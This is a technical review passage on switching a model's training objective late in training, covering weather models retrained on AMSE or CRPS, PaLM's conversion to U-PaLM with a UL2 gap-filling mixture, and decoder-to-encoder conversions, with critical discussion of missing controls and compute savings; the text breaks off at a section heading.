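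The main result is that retraining improved GraphCast's effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km. Effective resolution is the smallest wavelength at which a model behaves realistically, and it can be much coarser than the model's grid. The original model's five-day forecasts lacked a quarter of the real variation at 1,250 km, and more at shorter wavelengths. The retrained model smoothed medium-sized features slightly but had no comparable cutoff. Instead, its long forecasts had too much variation at wavelengths shorter than about 160 km. The improvement is large, but the ratio of the two figures is not a precise measure of it, because the first marks where the original model had too little variation and the second marks where the retrained model had too much.

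The rollouts were necessary. After the single-step stage alone, excess variation already appeared at 450 km, and the longer forecasts were less accurate than the original model's. Rollouts make a model trained on squared error blurrier, but here they removed much of the noise and left most of the detail. Subich and colleagues suspect that some slight smoothing remained because rollout training also implicitly requires each forecast to be a good starting point for the next step.

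The benefit was clearest for tropical cyclones. Across forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022, the original model made storms too weak, and the error grew with lead time. The retrained model's storms were about as strong as those in the European centre's analyses, which are somewhat weaker than observed. Both models had the same errors in storm position. This fits the explanation of the blurring, because cyclones are steered by winds that extend over thousands of kilometres, and training on squared error hardly weakens features that large. Five days ahead, both models placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original model made it unrealistically weak.

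Retraining also made forecasts of extreme surface winds at North American weather stations more realistic. Forecasts of extreme temperatures hardly changed, probably because temperature near the ground depends heavily on elevation, which the model always receives as an input. Rainfall forecasts got worse at short lead times and improved only a little at long ones. Rain is never negative and falls in patches, so a loss built on waves of different sizes doesn't suit it well.

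### How much the new loss contributed

The extra training might have improved the model under any loss, so Subich and colleagues repeated the whole retraining schedule twice, once with ordinary squared error and once with absolute error. Absolute error helped somewhat at medium scales, but both models still blurred small features heavily, so the gain in sharpness came from AMSE rather than the extra training.

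Some of the other gains did not require AMSE. Subich and colleagues grouped nine forecasts started 12 hours apart into a makeshift ensemble and scored it with CRPS, where lower is better. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface at 7.5 days, the score fell from 162.5 for the original model to 153.3 with AMSE. Retraining on squared error lowered it to 155.7, about three-quarters of the improvement. Absolute error gave the best score in eight of the twelve listed combinations of variable and lead time, including all those for humidity and wind, so it would have been at least as good a choice as AMSE for a developer who only wanted a better ensemble score.

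No version of GraphCast has been trained on AMSE from scratch for comparison. Subich and colleagues considered it but left it for future work because of the compute required. They thought a model that works with full-strength small features from the start might learn to predict them better, but that the smoothing under squared error might also help stabilize early training. The later cooldown experiment that reused AMSE gives some support to both ideas, since its from-scratch version reached a lower loss but sometimes produced noisy pixels.

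### Scoring a set of forecasts with CRPS

For a forecast given as a probability distribution, CRPS compares the stated and actual answers to every question of the form "will the value be at most x?" If F(x) is the forecast probability that it will, and y is the value that occurs, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A weather network doesn't output F directly. It produces a set of sample forecasts, called members, and the training program estimates the same score from them. With M members x₁ to x_M, the estimate has two parts:

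skill = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y|

spread = 1/(M(M − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

CRPS = skill − ½ × spread.

Despite its name, the "skill" term is an average error, so lower is better. The spread term is the average distance between two different members, and it lowers the score.

Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 3 or 7. If both members of a two-member ensemble predict 5, each is always wrong by 2 and the spread is zero, so the score is 2. If each member is instead an independent random draw from 3 and 7, it is right half the time and wrong by 4 the other half, so the average error is still 2. But the two draws differ by 4 half the time, so the average spread is also 2, and the expected score is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. The second ensemble contains no more information about which outcome will occur, and it scores better only because its spread reflects the uncertainty.

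Too much spread worsens the score as much as too little. With draws from 1 and 9, the average error is 4 and the average spread is 4, so the score is again 2. The factor of one-half in the formula creates this balance, and the expected score is lowest when the members follow the true odds.

The network computes each ensemble member separately from its own random input, so it can't coordinate them to get a better score. For example, it can't make an ensemble that always consists of one 3 and one 7, which would have an error of 2 and a spread of 4, for a perfect score of 0. A related weakness does appear during training. If every member but one equals the outcome exactly, the score is zero wherever the last member is, so training doesn't move that member toward the outcome. Some developers therefore use an "almost fair" version that weights spread very slightly less.

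CRPS also scores each location and variable separately. It would give a good score to an ensemble with the right range of temperatures in Paris and in Versailles, even if a single member had a heatwave in one and frost in the other. Each member's coherence as a map has to come from something else, usually the way the network receives its randomness.

### U-Cast: learning the weather first and the uncertainty second

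Training on CRPS takes a lot of compute because every step needs at least two forecasts of the same situation. Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026), in *U-Cast*, avoid most of this extra compute by training on single forecasts first. Their model is an 895-million-parameter U-Net, a standard image network that shrinks the map in stages and then enlarges it again. It forecasts 12 hours at a time on a fairly coarse 1.5-degree grid.

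Pretraining took 7 days on one H200 GPU, with 100 passes through the data and absolute error as the loss. The model then trained for 8 more passes on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), with two ensemble members per step. This took 1.2 GPU-days, or 15% of the total compute.

U-Cast produces different members from the same starting weather by using dropout to switch off a random 10% of the network's internal signals. Developers normally use dropout to prevent overfitting and turn it off once training ends, but U-Cast keeps it on, so each run gives a different forecast. Earlier weather models that used dropout this way had far too little spread. Rühling Cachay and colleagues attribute this to losses such as squared error, which do not reward spread, rather than to dropout itself.

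Rühling Cachay and colleagues pretrained on absolute error because, with only one forecast, the spread term in CRPS disappears and leaves the absolute error, |x − y|. The example with 3 and 7 shows why this might help. Replacing a forecast of 5 with random draws from 3 and 7 keeps the average absolute error at 2, so the model can learn a spread that reflects the real uncertainty without making the first term of CRPS worse. The same change would double the expected squared error from 4 to 8, so a model pretrained on squared error would start further from what CRPS rewards. This argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it by pretraining a second model on squared error.

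They did test the more important claim that pretraining on single forecasts is worthwhile. As a baseline, they trained the same network from scratch on CRPS alone, with the same total budget of 8.2 GPU-days. On 12-hour forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above sea level, the converted model reached a CRPS of 0.218, against 0.225 for the baseline. It needed fewer than 15,000 steps of CRPS training, while the baseline trained for more than 50,000. Across other variables, the baseline was mostly 3–5% worse at short range and 5–15% worse in the stratosphere. It caught up at long range for a few variables, including temperature near the ground.

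At equal compute, changing the objective late gave a better model than using the final objective throughout, probably because pretraining steps take less compute. The same amount of compute allowed 108 passes through the data for the converted model but only 50 for the baseline. A baseline with 108 passes would have needed roughly twice as much compute, and it might have matched or beaten the converted model. Conversion has no such advantage when the old and new losses take about the same compute per step, as in the spectral cooldown.

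The short second stage also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. U-Cast uses Muon, a recent optimiser that evens out the size of an update across directions. When Rühling Cachay and colleagues switched to AdamW, the usual choice in weather modelling, errors in the 500 hPa height forecast rose by up to 15% at one to three days. They think AdamW could reach similar quality with much more CRPS training, but that would cancel the reduction in compute. The figure of 15% of total compute therefore applies to the whole recipe, including Muon, and may not hold with another optimiser.

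### U-Cast's forecasts and their remaining faults

The CRPS stage takes little enough compute that Rühling Cachay and colleagues ran it four times from the same pretrained model, with different random seeds, and pooled the forecasts. This brought the total to 11.8 GPU-days. The pooled version had a lower CRPS than the European centre's physics-based ensemble in 93% of comparisons, by 5% on average. It roughly matched GenCast, Google DeepMind's ensemble model, which has an advantage in such comparisons because its native grid is finer.

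U-Cast is still overconfident. Its spread–skill ratio, the ensemble's spread divided by the error of its average forecast, should be close to 1 but is lower at short and medium range, especially for pressure and wind. The members use largely the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Pooling four conversions raised the ratio above 0.85 almost everywhere.

Rühling Cachay and colleagues also tried feeding random numbers into the network's internal layers instead of using dropout, which improved the spread but worsened CRPS for the first week of the forecast. Using four members per training step doubled the compute each step needed but helped only marginally. Surprisingly, lower dropout rates gave better spread than higher ones.

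U-Cast's ten-day forecasts also have too much fine-scale variation in wind, temperature and pressure, and their errors show artefacts near the poles. Forecasts become unstable after about 20 days, perhaps because the model never trained on rollouts. These faults may come from the grid or from the way the model predicts changes in the weather, so switching to CRPS didn't necessarily cause them.

U-Cast also needs little training compute in large part because its grid is coarse. Choi and Hong (2026), in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, point out that a quarter-degree grid has 36 times as many points, and that U-Cast used more compute per grid point than GenCast. Their model, Astra, works at quarter-degree resolution and matches GenCast's average skill with 9.8% of its training compute. Astra had no single-forecast stage. It first learned to turn random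 noise into a plausible six-hour change in the weather, then trained on a variant of CRPS. Pretraining on single forecasts is therefore one way to make an ensemble model with little compute, but developers who don't already have a single-forecast model may have other good options.

### Adding uncertainty to existing models

Many groups already have a trained model, and for them the relevant comparison is with the compute needed to train a new one from scratch. In *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers*, Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2025) converted WXFormer, a global model trained on squared error with rollouts of up to 16 steps, into a probabilistic model. They inserted random noise at three stages of the network, where it affects features of roughly 800, 400 and 200 km, and then trained all the weights on almost fair CRPS with ten ensemble members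 per step. By their count of passes through the network, this took 1.61% of the compute used to train the original model.

The resulting ensemble's CRPS was comparable to that of the European centre's ensemble over 15 days, and lower for humidity. It was overconfident in the first few days, but its spread–skill ratio approached 1 between days five and ten. High in the atmosphere, where the model has few vertical levels, it remained overconfident throughout. Schreck and colleagues didn't train an ensemble from scratch for comparison, but their result suggests that pretraining on absolute error isn't essential, since pretraining on squared error worked well enough here.

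This design also lets users adjust the spread after training by multiplying the noise by a constant. A multiplier of zero turns the ensemble back into a single forecast, and larger values increase the spread. In tests on forecasts four and a half days ahead, CRPS was best near the value used in training, so the conversion had already produced roughly the right amount of noise without later adjustment.

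In *Probabilistic Retrofitting of Learned Simulators*, Diaconu, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) applied the idea beyond weather, to networks that simulate fluids and other physical systems. They tested three network designs on five systems. In each design, a short random vector adjusts the network's internal signals in the same way at every location, so ensemble members tend to differ in coherent patterns rather than at isolated pixels. The new weights start very small, so the converted model initially behaves almost like the old one. The old weights have a lower learning rate than the new ones, to preserve what the model has learned.

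As a control, Diaconu and colleagues gave the original models the same amount of extra training on their old loss. The converted models had a 20–54% lower CRPS than these controls over long simulations. Some of this drop may come only from producing a spread of forecasts, since CRPS gives a single forecast no credit for spread. In the example with 3 and 7, drawing each value at its true odds halved the CRPS without any better knowledge of the outcome. Ordinary error also fell, by up to 30%, which is stronger evidence that the forecasts improved. In a large model pretrained on many physical systems, CRPS fell by up to 40% and ordinary error by up to 15%.

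Diaconu and colleagues hypothesize that CRPS works well for such conversions because it is close to absolute and squared error. Converting the same models to diffusion, the method behind GenCast, would mean teaching them the quite different task of removing noise. Testing this hypothesis directly would require converting the same model both ways with equal compute.

### One pretrained model, two new objectives

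The most recent of these projects starts from a model that already represents uncertainty. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherCraft, which turns each day's global weather into 37,800 tokens and is trained with log loss to predict the next day's tokens, much as a language model is. Sampling different tokens gives different forecasts. Li and colleagues then trained copies of this model on CRPS and on scores for extreme events.

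Training for the CRPS version used one-day forecasts for 500 updates and then two-day forecasts for 625 more. Choosing a token is a discrete step with no gradient, so the training had to use an approximate one. CRPS fell by 3% at one day, 6% at five days and 2% at 15 days, and errors in the average forecast also fell slightly. The gains were modest, as one might expect for a base model that was never limited to a single forecast. At 15 days, the converted model's CRPS was within 1% of that of a GenCast model trained on the same data, but at one day it was still 15% higher.

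Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the other copies to predict extremes. The reward was the number of correctly forecast events divided by the sum of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. On land, an event was at least three consecutive days of unusual heat or cold. For the oceans, they fed the forecasts into a separate ocean model and counted days of unusually warm water. After 100 updates, the score rose from 0.177 to 0.182 on land and from 0.556 to 0.560 at sea.

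The forecasts became slightly worse in other respects. General weather error rose by about 1% in both versions. The land version got better at catching hot and cold spells, but its average temperature error rose from 3.34 to 3.39 °C. A heat-health service might accept that trade even if an airline wouldn't.

| Model | Loss before → after | Extra compute relative to pretraining | From-scratch comparison | What was lost |
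|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Squared error → AMSE | About 7% | None | Short-range rainfall accuracy; some false detail at long range |
| U-Cast | Absolute error → CRPS | 17% | Converted model about 3% better on 12-hour temperature, at equal total compute | Not reported |
| WXFormer | Squared error → almost fair CRPS | 1.6% | None | Not reported |
| WeatherCraft | Log loss → CRPS | 1,125 updates; compute not reported | None | Not reported |
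| WeatherCraft | Log loss → extreme-event score | 100 updates; compute not reported | None | About 1% higher general weather error |

The compute shares are only loosely comparable. WXFormer's 1.6% is small partly because its pretraining included so many long rollouts. The same conversion would be 5% of the single-step part of pretraining alone. GraphCast's retraining spent most of its time on rollouts, and its single-step stage took only about 2% of a GPU-year. U-Cast has the largest share because its pretraining used so little compute, even though its conversion took little more than a day on one GPU. A developer planning a conversion would learn more from the number of training steps and the compute needed for each step under the new loss than from the percentage.

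## PaLM retrained on a mixture of gap-filling tasks for 0.16% more compute

Google first trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to predict the next token on 780 billion tokens of text. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained it a little longer on tasks that hide parts of a text for the model to fill in. They reported that this took 0.16% of the compute of the original training, compared with 1.6% for converting WXFormer into an ensemble model. They called the method UL2R and the new model U-PaLM. U-PaLM scored better than PaLM on most tests, and they estimated that making the switch partway through pretraining would have saved about half the compute. But the extra phase also lowered the learning rate, and they didn't measure how much PaLM would have gained from the lower rate alone.

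### Three ways to hide part of a sentence

The tasks come from *UL2* (2022), an earlier Google paper that proposed pretraining on a "mixture of denoisers", which are tasks in which the model restores missing text. The table shows the three denoisers used for U-PaLM applied to the sentence "The bank collapsed in March after heavy rain, so the whole school moved to higher ground."

| Task | Share of mixture | Text the model receives | Text it has to write |
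|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | 50% | The bank collapsed in March after heavy rain, | so the whole school moved to higher ground. |
| Short gaps | 25% | The bank collapsed in March after heavy rain, so the whole ____ higher ground. | school moved to |
| Long or heavy gaps | 25% | The bank ____ heavy rain, so the ____ higher ground. | collapsed in March after; whole school moved to |

Short gaps average three tokens and cover about 15% of a text, so the model has plenty of surrounding words to work from. The harder version hides up to half the text, as in the table, or uses gaps averaging 32 tokens, which is longer than the whole sentence. Prefix continuation is close to what PaLM already did, except that the loss excludes the words in the prefix.

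The loss is still log loss on each token. A preprocessing program puts a marker in each gap and moves the missing words to the end of the text, where the model writes them from left to right. Tay's later blog post *What happened to BERT & T5* describes this as a transformation of the data rather than a new loss function. PaLM's vocabulary had no gap markers, so Tay and colleagues reused its last 100 word pieces as markers. They also started each example with a label for the kind of task.

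The retraining also changed the network's attention pattern, which determines which words can affect how the network processes others. PaLM used causal attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. When PaLM processes "bank" in "The bank collapsed after heavy rain", it has no information about the rain, so its internal signals for that word can't reflect whether a riverbank or a company collapsed. It can only resolve the ambiguity when it processes later words. In U-PaLM, attention runs in both directions within the text the model receives, so "heavy rain" can affect "bank" directly. Attention within the model's own output is still causal, because the later words don't exist yet.

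### What the extra phase cost

The 540-billion-parameter model trained for 20,000 steps, each with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That comes to 1.3 billion tokens, or about 0.16% of the number used in its original training. All of them came from PaLM's existing training data, so new facts can't explain the improvement.

The phase took about five days on 512 of Google's TPU chips, or about 61,000 chip-hours. Tay and colleagues equate half of PaLM's compute with 4.4 million chip-hours, which puts the extra phase at about 0.7% of the original chip time. This is higher than the 0.16% figure for compute, probably because the small batches used the hardware less efficiently. Smaller models received proportionally more retraining, and for the 62-billion-parameter version the extra operations came to about 1% of pretraining.

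### Gains and losses

Tay and colleagues compared the models by their average score on 26 language tests, with zero or one worked example in the prompt, because the losses on the old and new tasks aren't comparable. They retrained the largest model from three points in its pretraining.

| Pretraining tokens before the switch | PaLM | After retraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 billion | 62.7 | 64.1 | 1.4 |
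| 329 billion | 63.8 | 66.2 | 2.4 |
| 780 billion | 66.5 | 69.4 | 2.9 |

At the end of pretraining, 21 of the 26 scores improved. Six tests accounted for almost four-fifths of the total gain. Four of these involve judging whether one statement follows from another, and the other two are sets of school science questions. On the easier science set, the score rose from 76.6 to 85.9.

Tay and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model from seven checkpoints. Retraining consistently improved the model, with the largest gains near the middle of pretraining and smaller ones as PaLM's own scores levelled off. The benefit remained after fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, retraining raised the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model's score from 83.4 to 86.1, and the 62-billion-parameter model's from 89.5 to 91.4.

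U-PaLM's most striking results were on 21 difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench collection. It did better than PaLM on 19 of them, and the average score rose from 64.3 to 67.7. The score for detecting sarcasm rose from 69.1 to 86.1. On a task that asks whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, even the 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Tay and colleagues think two-way attention helps with tasks like this, which is plausible but untested. They also chose some of the 21 tasks because PaLM had done little better than chance on them, which favors any later model in the comparison.

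Five of the 26 test scores fell, each by less than two points. Two of these tests cover pronoun reference, two cover reading comprehension, and one involves predicting the last word of a passage. On the last-word test, U-PaLM did worse than PaLM with one worked example in the prompt but better with none, so it's hard to say that the model lost a particular skill. U-PaLM also did noticeably worse on two BIG-Bench tasks. Its accuracy fell from 92.3 to 86.5 on putting events in a logical order, and from 91.2 to 87.5 on English proverbs.

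U-PaLM could also fill in blanks. Given a numbered list with a step missing, PaLM continued from the end of the list, while U-PaLM wrote the missing step. Tay and colleagues give only a few examples of this and no test score.

The ability to fill in blanks can be fragile. In *Llama-UL2*, a student project at Stanford, Wang applied the same method to Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. An early version filled in blanks only when the prompt contained about 186 of them, because every training example had contained about that many. Varying the length of the examples fixed this, but the model still tended to write a long phrase where a single word would do.

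### How a better score becomes a saving in compute

The claimed saving compares two ways to reach the same score. A developer with a half-trained PaLM can continue with next-token prediction or switch to the mixture for a short time. The saving is the ratio

compute for PaLM to reach a score ÷ compute for a retrained model to reach it.

The model retrained after 329 billion tokens scored 66.2, close to the finished PaLM's 66.5, and used about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 2.5 × 10²⁴. Tay and colleagues treat the two scores as comparable and report that PaLM used 2.35 times as many operations, which the abstract gives as approximately twice as many.

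The retrained model hadn't quite caught up, though. If PaLM's average rose steadily with the logarithm of its training tokens between the two checkpoints, it would have matched the retrained model's 66.2 after about 710 billion tokens, for a ratio of about 2.1. The estimate also depends heavily on CommitmentBank, a test with only 56 questions. Retraining raised that score from 48.2 to 71.4, or by 13 questions. Without this test, the retrained model trails the finished PaLM by 1.1 points instead of 0.3, and the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.7. That would still be a large saving for so little training, but the data don't support a figure as precise as "half the compute".

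The ratio varies with the timing of the switch because it depends on both the size of the gain and how quickly PaLM was still improving. The same gain replaces more pretraining when PaLM is improving slowly. Retraining after 182 billion tokens added only 1.4 points, but PaLM was improving so slowly that the retrained model scored higher than PaLM did after 329 billion tokens. The ratio for that switch was also about 2. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the saving was lowest near the start and end of pretraining.

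The gain was largest after the full 780 billion tokens, but nobody can calculate a saving at that point because Google didn't train PaLM any further. Tay and colleagues suggest that the ratio could have kept growing, since PaLM had seen few tokens for its size, but with only three checkpoints this is speculation. The checkpoints with more next-token training were also better after the switch, so pretraining on the simple objective was still useful.

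### The missing control

PaLM's pretraining had no proper cooldown. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists an initial learning rate of 10⁻², followed by inverse-square-root decay. Under this schedule, the rate halves only when the run becomes four times as long, so it never gets close to zero. The UL2R phase lowered the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, which alone could have improved the model. Even very short cooldowns improved the weather models of Subramanian and colleagues, though U-PaLM's extra phase was shorter still.

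The right control would be to continue training PaLM on next-token prediction for the same 20,000 steps, with the same data, batch size and learning rates. Tay and colleagues report no such run. They did find that a low constant learning rate worked about as well as a falling one, but the lower rate could still explain some of the gain, because even the constant rate was far below the one PaLM had been using. The claimed saving therefore comes from comparing a model whose learning rate had dropped with one whose rate had not. It is unknown how much of the average gain came from the new tasks. The ability to fill blanks must have come from them, since PaLM's earlier training included no gap markers.

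Wang ran a control of this kind on a much smaller scale. One copy of Llama 2 trained on the UL2 mixture, and another continued with next-token prediction on the same web text. Each copy trained on 4 billion tokens according to the results table, though another passage gives 2 billion. The scores below are percentages on four of the BIG-Bench tasks.

| Task | Llama 2 | More next-token training | UL2 mixture |
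|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying geometric shapes | 0.0 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Following directions | 53.7 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 53.6 | 54.1 | 58.6 |
| Understanding fables | 16.9 | 17.5 | 22.2 |

The average rose by 7 points with the mixture and by less than 2 with more next-token training. This suggests that the mixture itself helped, although half the improvement on shapes came from more next-token training alone. The evidence is weak, because guessing would score 50% on directions and sarcasm, and the mixture changed both the task and the attention pattern. Meta had also lowered Llama 2's learning rate during pretraining, so the experiment can't show how much PaLM would have gained from its first real cooldown.

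On two standard question-answering tests, the model trained on the mixture did about 2% worse than the original Llama 2. The control, trained on next-token prediction, declined by a similar amount, so Wang blames the drop on the quality of the web text rather than the new tasks.

Ending a conversion too early may leave the model worse than before. In *Model behavior during adaptation phase*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jlli reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores dropped sharply in the first few steps of UL2 training, then slowly recovered. A member of the AI company Together replied that this was common and that larger models tended to benefit more from the method.

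### What became of the method

Google soon combined UL2R with instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes Flan-U-PaLM, which was trained with UL2R and then on more than 1,800 such tasks. It did better than models with only one of the two treatments. It scored 75.4% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, when it reasoned step by step and took the most common of several answers. U-PaLM had scored 70.7% without this method, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

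Google used mixed objectives during pretraining itself for PaLM 2, PaLM's successor. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) describes PaLM 2 as trained on "UL2-like objectives", and Tay's blog post calls it probably the largest publicly disclosed model trained on such a mixture. *UL2* had already provided some evidence for starting early, since a 167-million-parameter model trained from scratch on the mixture beat one trained on next-token prediction on all nine measures. But that experiment didn't test whether switching late would have worked as well, and Tay and colleagues considered a from-scratch baseline for U-PaLM too expensive.

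Training on the mixture from the start gives the model fewer predictions to learn from per text, which matters less in a short final phase. Only the hidden tokens count towards the loss, so a 1,000-token text with 15% hidden provides 150 predictions, compared with almost 1,000 in next-token training. Tay therefore argues in the blog post that gap-filling should supplement next-token prediction rather than replace it. A later version of UL2 for models like PaLM adds plain next-token prediction to the mixture, according to *Birdie* (2024).

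Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried the opposite order in *OpenMoE*. They started an 8-billion-parameter model on a UL2 mixture, and it learned quickly at first but then almost stopped improving. They suggested that filling gaps had become too easy, and switched to next-token prediction after 780 billion tokens. They also reduced the share of code in the data when they switched, so the effect of the new objective is hard to isolate. For a larger model, they used the mixture for only the first 50 billion of 200 billion tokens.

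In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) converted Google's Gemma 2 models to a new architecture. They used the Gemma 2 weights as the starting point for both an encoder, which reads the input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output. They then trained one version on the UL2 mixture and another on prefix continuation alone. The UL2 version usually did better on tests of language understanding, and the prefix version usually wrote better answers. However, only the prefix version also learned from a teacher model's probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show which task is better. Zhang and colleagues also found that two-way attention was critical to performance, which supports the idea that part of U-PaLM's gain came from its new attention pattern.

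The converted Gemma models caught up with the originals after tens of billions of tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found conversion more effective than training from scratch. They trained the models on up to 2 trillion tokens, a quarter of the 8 trillion in Gemma 2's pretraining data. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) used the UL2 mixture to convert Gemma 3 models, again with about 2 trillion tokens. These results are good evidence that the mixture is useful, but they don't test whether a phase as short as U-PaLM's is enough, because 2 trillion tokens is roughly 1,500 times as many as U-PaLM needed.

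## Turning text generators into text encoders, and the reverse

U-PaLM could still write text after it was retrained on gap-filling. Developers also make a larger change, turning a model that writes text into an encoder, which only reads it, for uses such as classification and search. Experiments seem to disagree on how well this works. In one, converted models still trailed models trained as encoders from the start after 50 billion tokens of retraining, but in another, converted models matched or beat them after about the same amount. The experiments differed enormously in how much pretraining came before the conversion, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

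### Encoders, decoders and the attention mask

A *decoder*, such as PaLM, writes text one token at a time. An *encoder*, such as Google's BERT, takes in a whole text and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, a developer can average the vectors for each review and train a small classifier on the averages. For search, the encoder turns every document and query into a vector, and the search program returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Encoders get much less attention than chatbots but remain in heavy use. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of the basic BERT model in March 2025.

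Encoders and decoders are both Transformers, networks whose layers update each token's vector with a weighted mix of the tokens' vectors. A decoder has a causal mask, which sets the weights of all later tokens to zero. If each word in "I really like chocolate" is one token, each of the four tokens in an encoder can draw on all four, which makes 16 links. The causal mask leaves 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) describes this mask as the only difference between the two architectures. The mask has no trainable parameters, so a developer can remove it without changing the rest of the network. Developers often remove it too when they convert a decoder into a diffusion model, which fills in many words in parallel.

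A change of mask calls for a change of objective. Without the mask, predicting the next token would be trivial, because the network could copy the answer from its input. Encoders therefore train on masked language modelling, which replaces some tokens with a placeholder. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write the two losses as

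causal loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

masked loss = −Σᵢ∈M log p(xᵢ | the tokens outside M),

where M is the set of hidden positions. Hiding "like" and "chocolate" gives a masked loss with two terms, while the causal loss has four. As with U-PaLM's gap-filling, masked training gets fewer predictions out of each text but gives the model more context for each one.

Classification and search benefit from the extra context because the whole text is available before the model produces any output. With a causal mask, the vector for an early, ambiguous word such as "bank" can't reflect the words after it, and an average over the whole sentence includes such vectors. The benefit depends on the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues pretrained 610-million-parameter models on identical text and fine-tuned them without the causal mask. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another,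 contradicts it or does neither, the model with masked pretraining scored 82.6 and the one with causal pretraining scored 75.5. On finding names of people, places and organisations, the causal model did slightly better, at 92.7 against 92.2, perhaps because names can often be recognised with little context.

### Teaching T5 to continue ordinary text

An early conversion switched Google's T5 from gap-filling, its pretraining objective, to text generation. T5 is an *encoder-decoder*, like the converted Gemma models. Its decoder uses the encoder's vectors through extra connections called cross-attention. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, wanted to adapt T5 to new tasks by freezing all its weights and training only a short series of vectors placed before the input.

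Gap-filling prepared T5 poorly for prompt tuning, which trains only a few input vectors. In pretraining, T5 had never received text without gap markers, and every answer it learned to produce began with one. Ordinary fine-tuning easily overcomes the tendency to produce these markers, but Lester and colleagues expected that prompt tuning wouldn't. They therefore continued pretraining T5 on prefix continuation, the task that later made up half of U-PaLM's mixture. They did this once for each model size and reused the resulting model for every task.

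The conversion helped at all sizes, and longer conversions generally helped more, up to the maximum of 100,000 steps, or 10% of the number used in pretraining. Without it, only two of the five model sizes worked well. On many tasks the mid-sized models never learned to give a permitted answer and scored zero. Putting a marker at the start of the expected answers, to imitate pretraining, hardly helped. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, did well without conversion and gained little from it. Lester and colleagues didn't train a T5 from scratch on text continuation, so their results don't show how complete the conversion was.

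### Swapping objectives after 168 billion tokens

Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, provided the missing baselines. They worked in BigScience, an open research collaboration that was choosing a design for a large public model. They pretrained six models on 168 billion tokens each, one for each combination of three architectures and two objectives. The architectures were a decoder with the usual causal mask, a decoder with two-way attention within its input (as in U-PaLM), and an encoder-decoder. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters, and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion but needed about the same compute.

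The best pretraining objective depended on whether the model would then be instruction-tuned. Before this tuning, the causal decoder did best on tasks posed as prompts, scoring 44.2% on a broad set of tests where guessing scores 33%. Models pretrained on gap-filling were not far above chance. After instruction tuning, gap-filling worked better. On 11 further tests, the encoder-decoder pretrained this way scored 60.6, the two-way decoder 55.2 and the ordinary causal decoder 51.4. A developer who wants both a good text generator and a good base for instruction tuning therefore needs two models, and Wang and colleagues asked whether one could be made from the other.

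The researchers switched the mask and objective of the finished decoders and continued training. The gap-filling model needed 105 billion tokens of next-token prediction to match the loss of a causal model trained from scratch on 168 billion, a 37% reduction. The causal model, when switched to gap-filling, needed about 50 billion tokens, 30% as many as a gap-filling model trained from scratch.

These percentages leave out the base model's own pretraining. A developer who wants only a gap-filling model would use about 218 billion tokens by training a causal model first and converting it, compared with 168 billion by training the gap-filling model directly. Conversion saves compute when the base model already exists or when the developer wants both models. Producing both through conversion takes 1.3 times the compute of training one, while training them separately takes twice as much as training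 one.

Wang and colleagues don't explain why one direction needed so much less training. A likely reason is that their gap-filling task computes a loss on only about 18% of the tokens it processes. From 168 billion tokens, the causal model got 168 billion predictions and the gap-filling model roughly 30 billion. The causal base had therefore received much more training signal, and the gap-filling model trained from scratch was easier to match.

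They also ran the control that U-PaLM lacked. One copy of the causal model trained on gap-filling for 51 billion tokens, and another continued next-token prediction for the same number. After instruction tuning, the converted copy scored 54.9 on the 11 tests and the control 52.1, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The mask doesn't explain it either, because giving the control two-way attention only during fine-tuning left its score at 52.0. On the broader set of tests, however, the control with two-way attention tied with the converted model at 52.3, so the evidence that the gap-filling phase itself helped comes only from the 11 tests.

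Wang and colleagues tried to reuse the decoder half of the encoder-decoder pretrained on gap-filling. They fed the encoder an empty input and trained the decoder on next-token prediction. It did worse than a causal decoder trained from scratch, and they stopped once it was clear that it wouldn't catch up. They didn't test why. One plausible cause is that the decoder had always received its information about the text through cross-attention, and emptying the encoder removed that source, whereas switching the mask of a decoder-only model doesn't remove any information.

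### Fifty billion tokens after two trillion

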